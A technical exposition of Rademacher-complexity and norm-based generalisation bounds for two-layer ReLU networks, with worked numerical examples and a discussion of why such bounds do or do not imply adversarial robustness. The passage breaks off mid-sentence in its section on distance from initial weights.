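# Generalisation bounds for two-layer ReLU networks and what they imply for adversarial robustness

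## Two-layer networks, test error and adversarial perturbations

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. For neural networks, such bounds usually depend on the size of the weights and on how decisively the network classifies its training examples. Adversarial robustness is a different property, which a classifier has when small, deliberately chosen changes to an input leave its answer unchanged. Many trained networks lack it. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace this discovery to two groups. Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker can defeat a trained classifier by altering its input. Christian Szegedy's group independently found such alterations that were too slight for a person to see, which they named adversarial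 examples.

Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation for adversarial perturbations, which is that the layers of a network can greatly amplify a change in the input. Measures of this amplification also appear in generalisation bounds, which raises the question of whether a proof of low test error gives any assurance about robustness. Networks with a single hidden layer are the simplest neural networks in which to study this question.

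### A network small enough to compute by hand

A two-layer ReLU network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and feeds it to m hidden units. Unit j multiplies the input by its own weight vector w_j and computes ReLU(w_j·x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output is a weighted sum of the results:

f(x) = a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_m ReLU(w_m·x)

Some authors call these networks shallow, or one-hidden-layer. Many versions add a constant (a bias) inside each unit. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, omit it and note that an extra input coordinate fixed at 1 has the same effect. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the prediction is the sign of f(x).

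Here is a network with three hidden units and two inputs, at the point x = (1, 1):

| Unit | w_j | a_j | w_j·x | ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 7 − 2 + 0 = 5, so the prediction is +1. The third unit is off at x and stays off under any small enough change to x.

ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any c > 0. Multiplying w_j by c and dividing a_j by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. With c = 10 on the first unit, w_1 becomes (30, 40) and a_1 becomes 0.1, and the unit still contributes 0.1 × 70 = 7 at (1, 1). Yet the sum of the squares of all nine weights rises from 33 to about 2,507, so raw weight size means little by itself. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*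 (2024) therefore requires that a good bound stay the same under such rescaling. The product of |a_j| and the length of w_j stays the same, and the sum of these products over the units is the path norm P, which is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 here.

A second kind of rescaling changes the function but none of its predictions. Multiplying every a_j by ten, for example, raises the output at (1, 1) from 5 to 50. So the size of the output also means little by itself.

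### From training error to test error

Suppose the n training examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) are independent draws from an unknown distribution. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. The training loss is the average penalty over the n examples, the population loss is the expected penalty on a fresh draw, and the generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. When the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the population loss is the test error (strictly, the error on a finite test set only estimates it).

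Counting mistakes ignores how close each call was. The margin of a labelled example, in the definition that Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use, is y f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the prediction becomes more decisive. The ramp loss turns margins into penalties, with a threshold γ > 0:

- 1 if the margin is zero or negative,
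- 1 − margin/γ if the margin lies between 0 and γ,
- 0 if the margin is γ or more.

If the true label of (1, 1) is +1, its margin in the small network is 5. The ramp loss there is 0 for γ = 5 and 0.5 for γ = 10. For a whole sample, the training ramp loss lies between the share of examples the network gets wrong and the share whose margin is below γ.

The other ingredient is a measure of how flexible the class of candidate functions is. Take the sample inputs, throw away the labels, and assign each input a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal chance. Then look for the function in the class F that correlates best with these meaningless signs, and average over the random draws:

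R(F) = (1/n) × the average, over random signs, of the largest value of σ_1 f(x_1) + … + σ_n f(x_n) for f in F

This is the Rademacher complexity. Bartlett and Mendelson's definition also has a factor of 2 and an absolute value, which change only constants. A class containing one function has complexity zero, since a fixed function has no correlation with coin flips on average. A class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every labelling of the sample has complexity 1.

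Linear functions w·x, with ‖w‖ ≤ W and ‖x‖ ≤ B, show how R(F) depends on the size of the weights. The w that maximises the sum σ_1 w·x_1 + … + σ_n w·x_n points along the vector σ_1 x_1 + … + σ_n x_n, so the maximum is W times that vector's length. Because the random signs make the x_i partly cancel, the average length is at most B√n, whereas n vectors all pointing the same way could reach Bn. Dividing by n gives R(F) ≤ WB/√n, a bound in which the dimension d does not appear. Telgarsky (2021) gives the full calculation in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*.

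The standard theorem joins the pieces. Fix a class F, a threshold γ and a small failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

test error ≤ training ramp loss + 2 R(ramp loss of F) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The middle term is the complexity of the loss class, which is the set of functions obtained by applying the ramp loss to the members of F. The ramp is nowhere steeper than 1/γ, so this complexity is at most R(F)/γ. The last term accounts for the confidence level and is usually small. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.022.

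The ramp loss is never below the mistake count, so the test error is at most the population ramp loss. The proof then bounds the largest gap between population and training ramp loss over F. Replacing one training example changes this largest gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of many independent variables, shows that it is close to its average with high probability. To bound the average, the proof replaces the population loss with the loss on a second sample of n examples. The two samples have the same distribution, so swapping an example with its counterpart doesn't change the average. Deciding each swap by a coin flip puts a random sign in front of each difference in loss, which bounds the average by twice the Rademacher complexity.

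The guarantee covers every function in the class F at once, a property called uniform convergence. For a single network fixed before seeing any data, the average of n independent losses is close to its expected value, and no complexity term is necessary. Training, however, chooses the network because it does well on this sample, so the sample is no longer a fair test of it. A uniform guarantee applies to whatever network training produces, by any method, but its complexity term reflects the function in F that generalises worst. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) note in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that the complexity of the loss class matches the largest generalisation gap in the class up to constants. A large value therefore means that some function in F generalises badly, but that function may not be the trained network.

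The class F must also be fixed before seeing the data, but the size of the trained weights is known only after training. Neyshabur and colleagues handle this in the usual way, by proving the bound for a family of classes with different weight limits and dividing the failure probability among them.

Raising the threshold γ shrinks R(F)/γ but increases the training ramp loss, because more training examples fall short of the threshold. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that even when a network already classifies all its training data correctly, a more complex class can give a better bound if the margins grow enough to offset the added complexity. The margins must be measured relative to the network's complexity, though. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained AlexNet, a deep image classifier, on the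 CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins were similar in the two cases, and the random labels showed up as the harder problem only after the margins were divided by a measure of the network's complexity.

### Perturbations and the radius γ/L

A perturbation is a vector v added to the input, and its size depends on the choice of norm. The l2 norm is ordinary length. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry, so a limit of ε in this norm allows every coordinate to move by ε at the same time. In high dimension the two norms can give very different sizes, so a robustness figure means little without its norm. For example, changing every value by 0.03 in an image with 3,072 pixel values gives a perturbation with l-infinity size 0.03 and l2 size of about 1.7.

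The robust error at radius ε is the share of population inputs that the network misclassifies under at least one perturbation of size at most ε. This definition assumes that the true label is constant within distance ε of each input. A zero perturbation counts, so the robust error is never below the test error. The robust loss is the average over inputs of the largest loss within that distance. One can compute both quantities on the training set or on new data.

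Relating perturbations to margins requires the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over a stated domain. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, L equals the greatest length of the gradient, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) recall in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A ReLU network has kinks, but it is linear between them, so L is the greatest gradient length among the linear pieces. In the three-unit example, the plane divides into six wedges according to which units are on. The gradient is longest in the wedge where only the first unit is on. It equals (3, 4) there, so L = 5.

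A perturbation of size ε can change the output by at most Lε, so a point with margin γ keeps a margin of at least γ − Lε, and its label cannot change while ε is below γ/L. At (1, 1) the margin is 5 and L is 5, so this radius is 1. The nearest point where the output falls to zero is (−0.2, 0.4), about 1.34 away, so the guarantee is correct but somewhat pessimistic. For l-infinity perturbations, the relevant L is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries, which is 7, and the radius drops to about 0.71.

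With more than two classes, the margin is the winning score minus the runner-up, and Brau and colleagues divide it by L√2 in the l2 case, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. They also stress that the guarantee concerns only stability, so a network that is wrong at x will stay wrong within the radius. A large margin is useful here only if L is known and small, so *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) trains networks to increase the margin relative to an upper bound on L.

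### Three claims about a trained network

Discussions of generalisation and robustness often run together three statements:

1. The test error is low.
2. The robust test error is low.
3. The robust training error predicts the robust test error, meaning that the robust generalisation gap is small.

Low robust test error implies low test error, but the converse is false, as an example with two inputs shows. Suppose every input has the form (0.01y, y), where y = ±1 is the label, so either coordinate determines the label. Let f(x) = 100x_1, which a two-layer network computes as 100 ReLU(x_1) − 100 ReLU(−x_1), and let g(x) = x_2. Both have zero test error and a margin of 1 on every example. But g has Lipschitz constant L = 1, so no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its prediction, while f has L = 100, which reduces that radius to 0.01. Shifting the first coordinate by 0.02 against the label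 makes f misclassify every input.

Linear functions with weight vectors of length up to 100 have complexity at most about 100/√n on these inputs, so with γ = 1 and a hundred million examples, the standard theorem guarantees that f has a test error of at most just over 2 per cent. But its robust error at ε = 0.02 is 100 per cent. The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant matters in both calculations, but more data can make up for a small ratio in the generalisation bound, whereas the radius γ/L does not depend on the number of examples.

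The gap between robust training error and robust test error is a separate measure. For f it is zero, because the network fails on every perturbed training point and every perturbed test point. A small gap is therefore good only when robust training error is also low. In practice, robust training error can be low while the gap is large. Yin and colleagues reported in 2018 on a ResNet (another deep image classifier) that had undergone adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which means it was fitted to perturbed versions of its training examples. It reached about 96 per cent accuracy on attacked training images and 47 per cent on attacked test images. These figures measure accuracy against one particular attack, so the true robust accuracy could be no higher, but a drop of 49 points is far larger than is usual for the same kind of network on unperturbed images.

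An ordinary generalisation bound uses the loss on unperturbed training examples to bound the test error on new examples from the same distribution. It does not cover adversarial perturbations, which an attacker chooses after looking at the network. Yin and colleagues show that the same theorem holds for the robust loss if the worst loss within a neighbourhood of each input replaces the ordinary loss in every term, including the complexity term. The complexity term is the difficult one, because a bound on the complexity of the ordinary loss class does not by itself bound the complexity of the robust loss class.

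## Bounds from parameter counts and weight norms

The only quantity left to bound in the margin theorem is the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks. The earliest bounds depend on the number of weights, and later ones on their norms.

### Counting parameters

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For two-layer ReLU networks it grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, which is about dm. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, recall that the same is true of the pseudodimension, the corresponding measure for real-valued outputs. The generalisation gap is then at most of order

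√(dm/n)

if one leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so this expression passes 1 at the seventeenth hidden unit. With 1,000 units it is about 7.8. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 307 million images.

A sharper proof would not help much, because a wide enough network with unrestricted weights can fit any labels. The n inputs have distinct projections t_1 < … < t_n along some direction. If t is the projection of an input, the units, which now need biases, can compute ReLU(t − t_1), ReLU(t − t_2) and so on. Each unit changes the function's slope at one data point, so n units (one of them constant) can produce a piecewise linear function that passes through all the labels. A class of networks this wide can fit random labels as easily as true ones, so no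 useful uniform guarantee can hold for it. But the function has to be steep wherever two neighbouring projections are close together and their labels differ, and a steep function requires large weights. A limit on the size of the weights can therefore exclude such functions, however many units the network has.

### The path-norm bound

Let F be the class of all two-layer ReLU networks, of any width, whose path norm is at most P, and let the inputs have length at most B. Then the complexity of F is at most 2PB/√n. A short proof follows.

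ReLU is positively homogeneous, so the length of each weight vector can move outside the unit:

a_j ReLU(w_j·x) = a_j ‖w_j‖ ReLU(u_j·x), where u_j = w_j/‖w_j‖ has length 1

Write S(u) = σ_1 ReLU(u·x_1) + … + σ_n ReLU(u·x_n) for the correlation of a single unit with the random signs. The correlation of the whole network is then

σ_1 f(x_1) + … + σ_n f(x_n) = a_1‖w_1‖ S(u_1) + … + a_m‖w_m‖ S(u_m)

The absolute values of the coefficients on the right add up to the path norm, so the sum is at most P times the largest |S(u)| over vectors u of length at most 1. A network that puts its whole path norm on the best single unit attains this value. Maximising over networks therefore reduces to maximising over single units, and the result does not depend on the width m.

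Next, we remove the absolute value. Since u = 0 gives S = 0, the maximum of S and the maximum of −S are both nonnegative, so |S(u)| is at most their sum. Flipping all the random signs turns one maximum into the other without changing any probabilities, so the two have the same average. The average maximum of |S| is therefore at most twice the average maximum of S.

The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A priori generalization error for two-layer ReLU neural network through minimum norm solution*, quote it from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. It relies on the fact that ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. Hold σ_2, …, σ_n fixed and average the maximum of S over the two values of σ_1. The average is half the largest value, over pairs u and v, of

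ReLU(u·x_1) − ReLU(v·x_1) + T(u) + T(v)

where T collects the terms for the other examples. The difference of the two ReLUs is at most |u·x_1 − v·x_1|. Swapping u and v doesn't change T(u) + T(v), so one can always order the pair to make u·x_1 − v·x_1 positive, and the absolute value is unnecessary. The result is exactly the average that one would get with u·x_1 in place of ReLU(u·x_1). Repeating the step for each example removes every ReLU.

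What remains is the class of linear functions u·x with u of length at most 1, for which the average of the maximum correlation is at most B√n. Multiplying by P and by 2, and dividing by n, gives

R(F) ≤ 2PB/√n

and the margin theorem becomes

test error ≤ training ramp loss + 4PB/(γ√n) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The main term depends on the weights, inputs and margin only through the ratio PB/γ. This ratio stays the same if one rescales the inputs and adjusts the weights to match, or multiplies the output by a constant. With 50,000 examples, the main term is below 1 only if PB/γ is below 56, and below 0.1 only if PB/γ is below 5.6.

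The network with three hidden units from the previous section has P = 8. If it classifies 40,000 training examples of length at most 2, each with a margin of at least 2, the training ramp loss at γ = 2 is zero. The main term is 4 × 8 × 2/(2 × 200) = 0.16 and the confidence term for δ = 0.01 is about 0.024, so the test error is at most about 18 per cent. Counting parameters gives a much smaller value here, since √(dm/n) is only 0.012. If we replace each unit with 10,000 identical copies and divide each a_j by 10,000, the function and the path norm don't change, so the bound stays at 18 per cent. However, the number of hidden weights rises to 60,000, and √(dm/n) rises to 1.22.

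The same inequality limits how well networks of small path norm can fit noise. If F can fit every labelling of the sample with margin γ, then R(F) is at least γ, so P must be at least γ√n/(2B). For 50,000 inputs of length at most 1, this lower limit on P is about 112γ. The generalisation bound for any class that can fit arbitrary labels with margin γ therefore has a main term of at least 2, which makes the bound vacuous.

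### Other norms on the same weights

If every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, an l1 version of the path norm may give a better bound. It replaces the length of w_j with the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) already used l1 constraints of this type. Li, Ma and Wu (2020) state in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* that networks whose l1 path norm (counting biases) is at most Q have complexity at most 2Q√(2 ln(2d+2)/n), again at any width. The proof differs from the one above only in the last step. The maximum over u of the linear correlation is now the largest absolute value among the coordinates of σ_1 x_1 + … + σ_n x_n, and the largest of d such random sums grows only with the square root of ln d.

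The better version depends on how the weights are spread over the coordinates. This example ignores biases and uses inputs whose 3,072 entries are all +1 or −1, so B = √3,072, or about 55. If each hidden unit uses a single input coordinate, then Q = P and the l1 bound is smaller by a factor of about 13. If each unit spreads its weight evenly over all coordinates, then Q is 55 times P and the l1 bound is about four times larger.

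Other bounds measure each layer separately. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the hidden weight vectors w_j, and let a be the vector of output weights. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) gives a bound in terms of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which for two layers is ‖a‖‖W‖_F. For deep networks, the bound has a factor that doubles with every layer, because the proof removes layers one at a time and each removal adds a factor of 2. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) reduces this exponential factor to the square root of the depth. Its proof also removes layers one at a time, with the same reduction to a single unit as in the path-norm proof, but does so inside a logarithm, where the factors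 of 2 add up instead of multiplying. For two layers this makes little difference. The theorem gives a complexity of at most about 2.67 B‖a‖‖W‖_F/√n, slightly worse than the constant of 2 from the direct argument.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path norm is never larger than this product:

P = |a_1|‖w_1‖ + … + |a_m|‖w_m‖ ≤ ‖a‖‖W‖_F

In the three-unit network, the Frobenius product is about 12.7 and the path norm is 8. Rescaling the first unit by ten, as before, raises the product to about 112 but leaves the path norm at 8. The two are equal after rescaling every unit so that |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, because ‖a‖ and ‖W‖_F then both equal the square root of the path norm. Limiting the path norm to P therefore allows exactly the same functions as limiting the Frobenius product to P. Using the path norm improves the bound only when one evaluates it on a given set of weights.

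Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's 2017 bound combines two measures of each layer. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The (1,2)-norm, which some papers write as the (2,1)-norm of the transpose, is the sum of the lengths of the rows, N = ‖w_1‖ + … + ‖w_m‖. In the restatement by Golowich and colleagues, applied to two layers, the complexity is of order

(B/√n) ‖a‖ (‖W‖^(2/3) + N^(2/3))^(3/2)

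apart from logarithmic factors. This is never less than ‖a‖N B/√n. The hidden-layer norms have a fixed order:

‖W‖ ≤ ‖W‖_F ≤ N ≤ √m ‖W‖_F

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the path norm gives the smallest of these bounds for a two-layer network, and the (1,2)-norm gives the largest. In compensation, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound can use each layer's distance from a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as the initial weights, instead of its distance from zero.

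Two example networks show how large the differences can be. Both have m hidden weight vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another, which requires m ≤ d. Network A has a_j = 1/√m for every unit. Network B has a_1 = 1 and all other output weights zero, so its output depends only on the first hidden unit.

| Quantity | Network A | Network B | Network A with m = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
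| Spectral product ‖a‖‖W‖ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path norm P | √m | 1 | 32 |
| Frobenius product ‖a‖‖W‖_F | √m | √m | 32 |
| Product with the (1,2)-norm, ‖a‖N | m | m | 1,024 |

In network B the path norm is smaller than the Frobenius product by a factor of √m, because unused units add nothing to the path norm. In both networks the (1,2)-norm adds a further factor of √m. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) states more generally that the gap between the (1,2)-norm and the Frobenius norm can become arbitrarily large as the matrix grows. For network A with 1,024 units, inputs of length 1 and 50,000 examples, the path-norm complexity is 2 × 32/√n, or about 0.29. The expression with the (1,2)-norm is about 4.6, before its constants and logarithms are included.

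For network A, the spectral product is the smallest entry and would give by far the best bound if a bound could depend on it alone.

### Lower bounds

How much better could a bound in terms of the path norm be? Take N inputs of length B that are all perpendicular to one another, which is possible if d ≥ N, with arbitrary labels y_i = ±1. The linear function v·x with

v = (γ/B²)(y_1 x_1 + … + y_N x_N)

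has a margin of exactly γ on every point, and v has length γ√N/B. A two-layer network computes it as ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(−v·x), with a path norm of twice that length. So networks with path norm P can fit every labelling of about (PB/2γ)² points with margin γ. The upper bound on complexity limits the number of such points to (2PB/γ)². The two figures differ by a factor of 16, which corresponds to a factor of 4 in the generalisation bound. In high dimension, then, no bound that uses only P, B, γ and n can be much smaller than the one above. A better bound has to use more information, either about the data or about which networks training produces.

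The fat-shattering dimension of a class is the largest number of points that it can fit with margin γ under every possible labelling. (The general definition measures the margin from a common threshold, which need not be zero.) Vardi and colleagues use it for lower bounds because it gives a lower bound on the number of examples that any learning method needs if it has to work for every distribution. A large Rademacher complexity is weaker evidence that many examples are needed, because it grows with the range of the outputs, whereas a bounded loss such as the ramp loss does not depend on how far outputs go beyond the margin γ. For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most M, the Rademacher complexity can be as large as MB/√n in any dimension, but the fat-shattering dimension is of the order of the smaller of (MB/γ)² and d.

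This distinction matters for the spectral norm. Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of networks with a limit on the Schatten p-norm of each layer's weight matrix. This norm is the p-norm of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions). Setting p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and letting p go to infinity gives the spectral norm, the largest singular value. For p of at least 2, the lower bound contains a factor m^(1/2 − 1/p). This factor is 1 in the Frobenius case, where the bound matches the known upper bounds in its dependence on the norms, and rises to √m in the spectral case. But as Vardi and colleagues point out, the construction needs a network with several outputs, and it concerns Rademacher complexity, so it left open whether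 a classifier with one output needs more examples as it gets wider.

### Is a limit on the spectral norm enough?

ReLU never increases distances, so the Lipschitz constant L of a two-layer network is at most ‖a‖‖W‖. Limiting this product limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change the output, at any width. Without the ReLU, the same limit would also give a generalisation guarantee at any width, because f would be a linear function whose weight vector has length at most ‖a‖‖W‖.

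For ReLU networks, Vardi and colleagues proved that it does not. Let ‖a‖ be at most A and ‖W‖ at most S. In sufficiently high dimension, the class of networks of width m can fit every labelling of about

c · m · (ASB/γ)²

points with margin γ, where c is a universal constant. (The theorem applies once this number exceeds a constant multiple of 1 + S² + m.) Doubling the width doubles the number of examples that learning requires in the worst case, although the limit AS on the Lipschitz constant stays the same.

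The width matters because the activation function removes cancellations. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with an m by m matrix whose entries are 1/√m or −1/√m at random. Its expected spectral norm stays below a constant that does not depend on m. Taking the absolute value of every entry makes them all 1/√m and raises the spectral norm to exactly √m. A ReLU network can compute these absolute values with twice as many units, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If each column of the matrix holds the hidden layer's responses to one input, then without the absolute values, positive and negative responses largely cancel, and no output vector a of length 1 can produce large outputs on most of the m inputs at once. With the absolute values, all responses are positive, and the output vector with all entries equal to 1/√m gives an output of 1 on every input. The formal proof exploits this effect using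 networks with random weights of small spectral norm.

A limit on the Frobenius norm is enough. For ReLU this follows from the path-norm bound, since P ≤ ‖a‖‖W‖_F, and earlier proofs for the Frobenius norm also relied on positive homogeneity. Vardi and colleagues extend the result to every Lipschitz activation function that equals 0 at 0, with additional logarithmic factors in n. The number of examples is then of order (A‖W‖_F B/γ)² for an activation function with Lipschitz constant 1. This is consistent with the lower bound, because ‖W‖_F² can be as large as m‖W‖², as it is for Network A, and the lower bound contains the same factor of m.

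Hence a small Lipschitz constant does not by itself explain why a wide network generalises. A limit on the Frobenius product, however, also limits the spectral product, so it controls both the number of examples needed and L, as does a limit on the path norm. The resulting limit on L may be very loose. For network A with 1,024 units, it is 32, although the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

The negative result has conditions that an application may not meet. It needs a kink in the activation function at zero, and it allows W to be any matrix within the norm limit. Vardi and colleagues show that changing either condition can make the spectral norm sufficient:

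- For smooth activation functions whose Taylor coefficients shrink fast enough, the number of examples depends on the spectral norms and the activation function, and not on the width. One example is a smoothed ReLU with a sharpness parameter r, where (AK/γ)² examples are enough and K is at most SB/2 + r(SB)² exp((rSB)²)/√π. With SB = 1, this limit on K is about 2 for r = 1. For r = 3, where the smoothed function is within 0.1 of ReLU everywhere, it is already about 13,700, so the guarantee is of little practical use for anything close to ReLU.
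- In a convolutional layer, all units apply the same small filter to different patches of the input. The spectral norm of the whole layer is at least the length of the filter, so limiting it keeps every unit under control. The number of examples then depends on how many patches share an input coordinate, and not on the number of patches. If a maximum over the patches replaces the weighted sum at the output, a factor of ln m comes back, and a matching lower bound shows that it is unavoidable.

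The dimension condition is harder to dismiss, since the theorem requires d to grow with the width and the norms, while images have a fixed number of pixels. For fixed d and a limit on the Frobenius product, Vardi and colleagues prove a different lower bound, of order (PB/γ)√d points, as long as this is well above d and below the number of parameters. (P can stand for the Frobenius product here because both limits allow the same functions.) The best upper bound that doesn't depend on the width is still (PB/γ)². With d = 3,072 and PB/γ = 1,000, the lower bound is about 55,000 and the upper bound is a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Vardi and colleagues left open which bound is closer to the truth.

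### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, compare the layer-by-layer bounds and describe them as "largely vacuous by large margins". Their own bound interpolates between parameter counts and norms by using Schatten quasi-norms with small p, which approach the rank of the matrix as p goes to zero. In that limit, a hidden layer of rank r gives a gap of order √(r(d+m)/n), because a matrix of rank r has only about r(d+m) free parameters. With d = 3,072, m = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, a rank of 10 lowers the estimate from 7.8 to about 0.9, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

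A two-layer network may not have such a low rank, though. Ledent and colleagues motivate the bound with evidence that training pushes deep networks towards low rank. The clearest theorem concerns networks without activation functions, where keeping the sum of squared weights across D layers small amounts to keeping the Schatten quasi-norm of the layers' product small, with p = 2/D. With two layers, p is 1, so the penalty is on the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank only mildly. They also mention a bound for two-layer networks that depends on Frobenius norms and is non-vacuous in several cases. It covers two smooth activation functions but not ReLU, and it uses the training error averaged over random perturbations of the weights instead of the training error of the network itself.

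Work on the path norm has focused on regression, where the labels are noisy real numbers and there is no margin. *Shallow ReLUs Networks in Lp-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (Li, Liu and Shi, 2026) analyses two-layer networks that minimise the squared training error plus a multiple of the l1 path norm. It assumes that the target function belongs to the Barron space, the set of functions that infinitely wide two-layer networks of finite path norm can represent. For ReLU, the estimation error then falls like n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to a logarithm, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve the exponent. Earlier analyses had reached this rate with other penalties, including a path norm based on Euclidean length, but the best previous rate for the l1 path norm was n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)).

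The improvement over 1/√n shrinks as the dimension d grows. At d = 10 the exponent is 0.565, against 0.545 for the earlier l1 result. At d = 3,072 it is 0.5002, and with 50,000 examples the difference from 1/√n is less than 1 per cent, smaller than the logarithmic factor. For inputs the size of images, the sharper theory therefore gives almost the same dependence on n as the simple derivation.

Li, Liu and Shi also note that two networks can compute the same function and have different path norms. Adding a pair of units that cancel, ReLU(w·x) and −ReLU(w·x), raises P by 2‖w‖ without changing the function, whereas rescaling a unit changes neither. The margin bound holds for the function, so one may use the smallest path norm of any network that computes it. The path norm of the trained weights may be larger than this minimum.

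A small path norm also restricts what the network can fit. Li and Yang (2026), in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations with norm constrained ReLU neural networks*, measure how well two-layer networks of limited path norm approximate smooth functions when both the values and the gradients have to be close. For functions with k derivatives of bounded size, where k is at least 2 and less than (d+3)/2, and for wide enough networks, they guarantee an error of order

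P^(−(k−1)/((d+3)/2 − k))

With d = 10 and k = 2, halving this error takes a path norm about 23 times larger. The generalisation bound depends on P/√n, so keeping it at the same level takes about 500 times as many examples. An earlier result by Yang and Zhou, which Li and Yang extend, covers only the error in the function's values. Halving that error takes a path norm about 4.8 times larger and about 23 times as many examples. These figures come from upper bounds on the error, and particular functions may be easier to approximate. Under these guarantees, though, matching a function's gradient, which governs its response to small perturbations, takes a much larger path norm and many more examples than matching its values.

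## Bounds from distance to the initial weights

The norms in the bounds so far measure how far the weights are from zero. But training starts from random weights, which can account for most of the norm in a wide network. A common scheme, Kaiming initialisation, draws each weight from a normal distribution, usually with variance 2/d for the hidden weights and 2/m for the output weights. The initial weight vectors w_j^0 then have length about √2, the output weights have an average absolute value of about 1.13/√m, and the path norm is about 1.6√m before training begins. For 50,000 inputs of length 1 and a threshold of γ = 1, this makes the main term of the path-norm bound pass 1 at about 1,200 hidden units. Yet the untrained network does not depend on the data, so a bound for it needs no complexity term.

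Only the difference between the trained and the initial weights depends on the data. In 2018, Neyshabur and colleagues measured this difference in two-layer ReLU networks with 8 to 32,768 hidden units. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent without explicit regularisation, stopping when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data. A network with 128 units could fit every training label, but wider networks still had lower test error.

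As the width grew, the Frobenius norm of the hidden weights W first fell and then rose, whereas their distance from the initial matrix W^0 fell. The trained weight vectors were almost perpendicular to their starting values in small networks and almost aligned with them in large ones. For the output weights, the norm and the distance from initialisation were similar and both decreased with width, so there is little to gain from using the distance instead of the norm for that layer.

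Neyshabur and colleagues explain the pattern by considering an infinitely wide hidden layer. At random initialisation, this layer already contains every possible unit, so only the output weights need training. By the same reasoning, the hidden weights need to move less in a wide finite layer than in a narrow one.

### Capacity unit by unit

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's 2017 bound can use the distance from the initial weights, but measures it in the (1,2)-norm. If all m hidden units move equally far, the distance in this norm is √m times the Frobenius distance. Neyshabur and colleagues avoid the extra factor by treating each hidden unit separately. They define a unit's capacity as the distance its weight vector has moved, ‖w_j − w_j^0‖, and its impact as the size of its output weight, |a_j|. In their experiments, capacity and impact both fell faster than 1/√m as m grew, so the sum over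 all units of capacity times impact also fell.

Their theorem fixes a limit β_j on the capacity and a limit α_j on the impact of each unit. With one output, the complexity of the ramp loss class is then at most

(4.83/(γ√n)) × the sum over j of α_j (β_j B + r_j)

where r_j is the root-mean-square value of w_j^0·x over the training inputs. The terms α_j β_j B are the cost of moving the hidden weights. The terms α_j r_j are the cost of choosing output weights for the random units that were there at the start.

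The proof of the path-norm bound, which moves the length of w_j outside the unit, does not work here. Rescaling a vector that lies within β_j of w_j^0 can take it out of that range. The new proof instead compares two networks in the class, with weights (a, w) and (a′, w′), on a single input x. The contributions of unit j differ by at most

|w_j·x| |a_j − a′_j| + α_j |w_j·x − w′_j·x|

and |w_j·x| is at most β_j‖x‖ + |w_j^0·x|. Only differences of linear functions remain, so an argument like the one behind the contraction lemma can replace the network, one training example at a time, with a sum of linear functions of the a_j and the w_j. For the functions of w_j, the starting point costs nothing, because w_j^0·x is a single fixed function, and only the distance β_j counts.

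To cover all trained networks, Neyshabur and colleagues divide the failure probability among classes with different limits, as explained earlier. Each class has 2m limits, so the number of classes grows exponentially with the width. The complexity term of the resulting bound is of order

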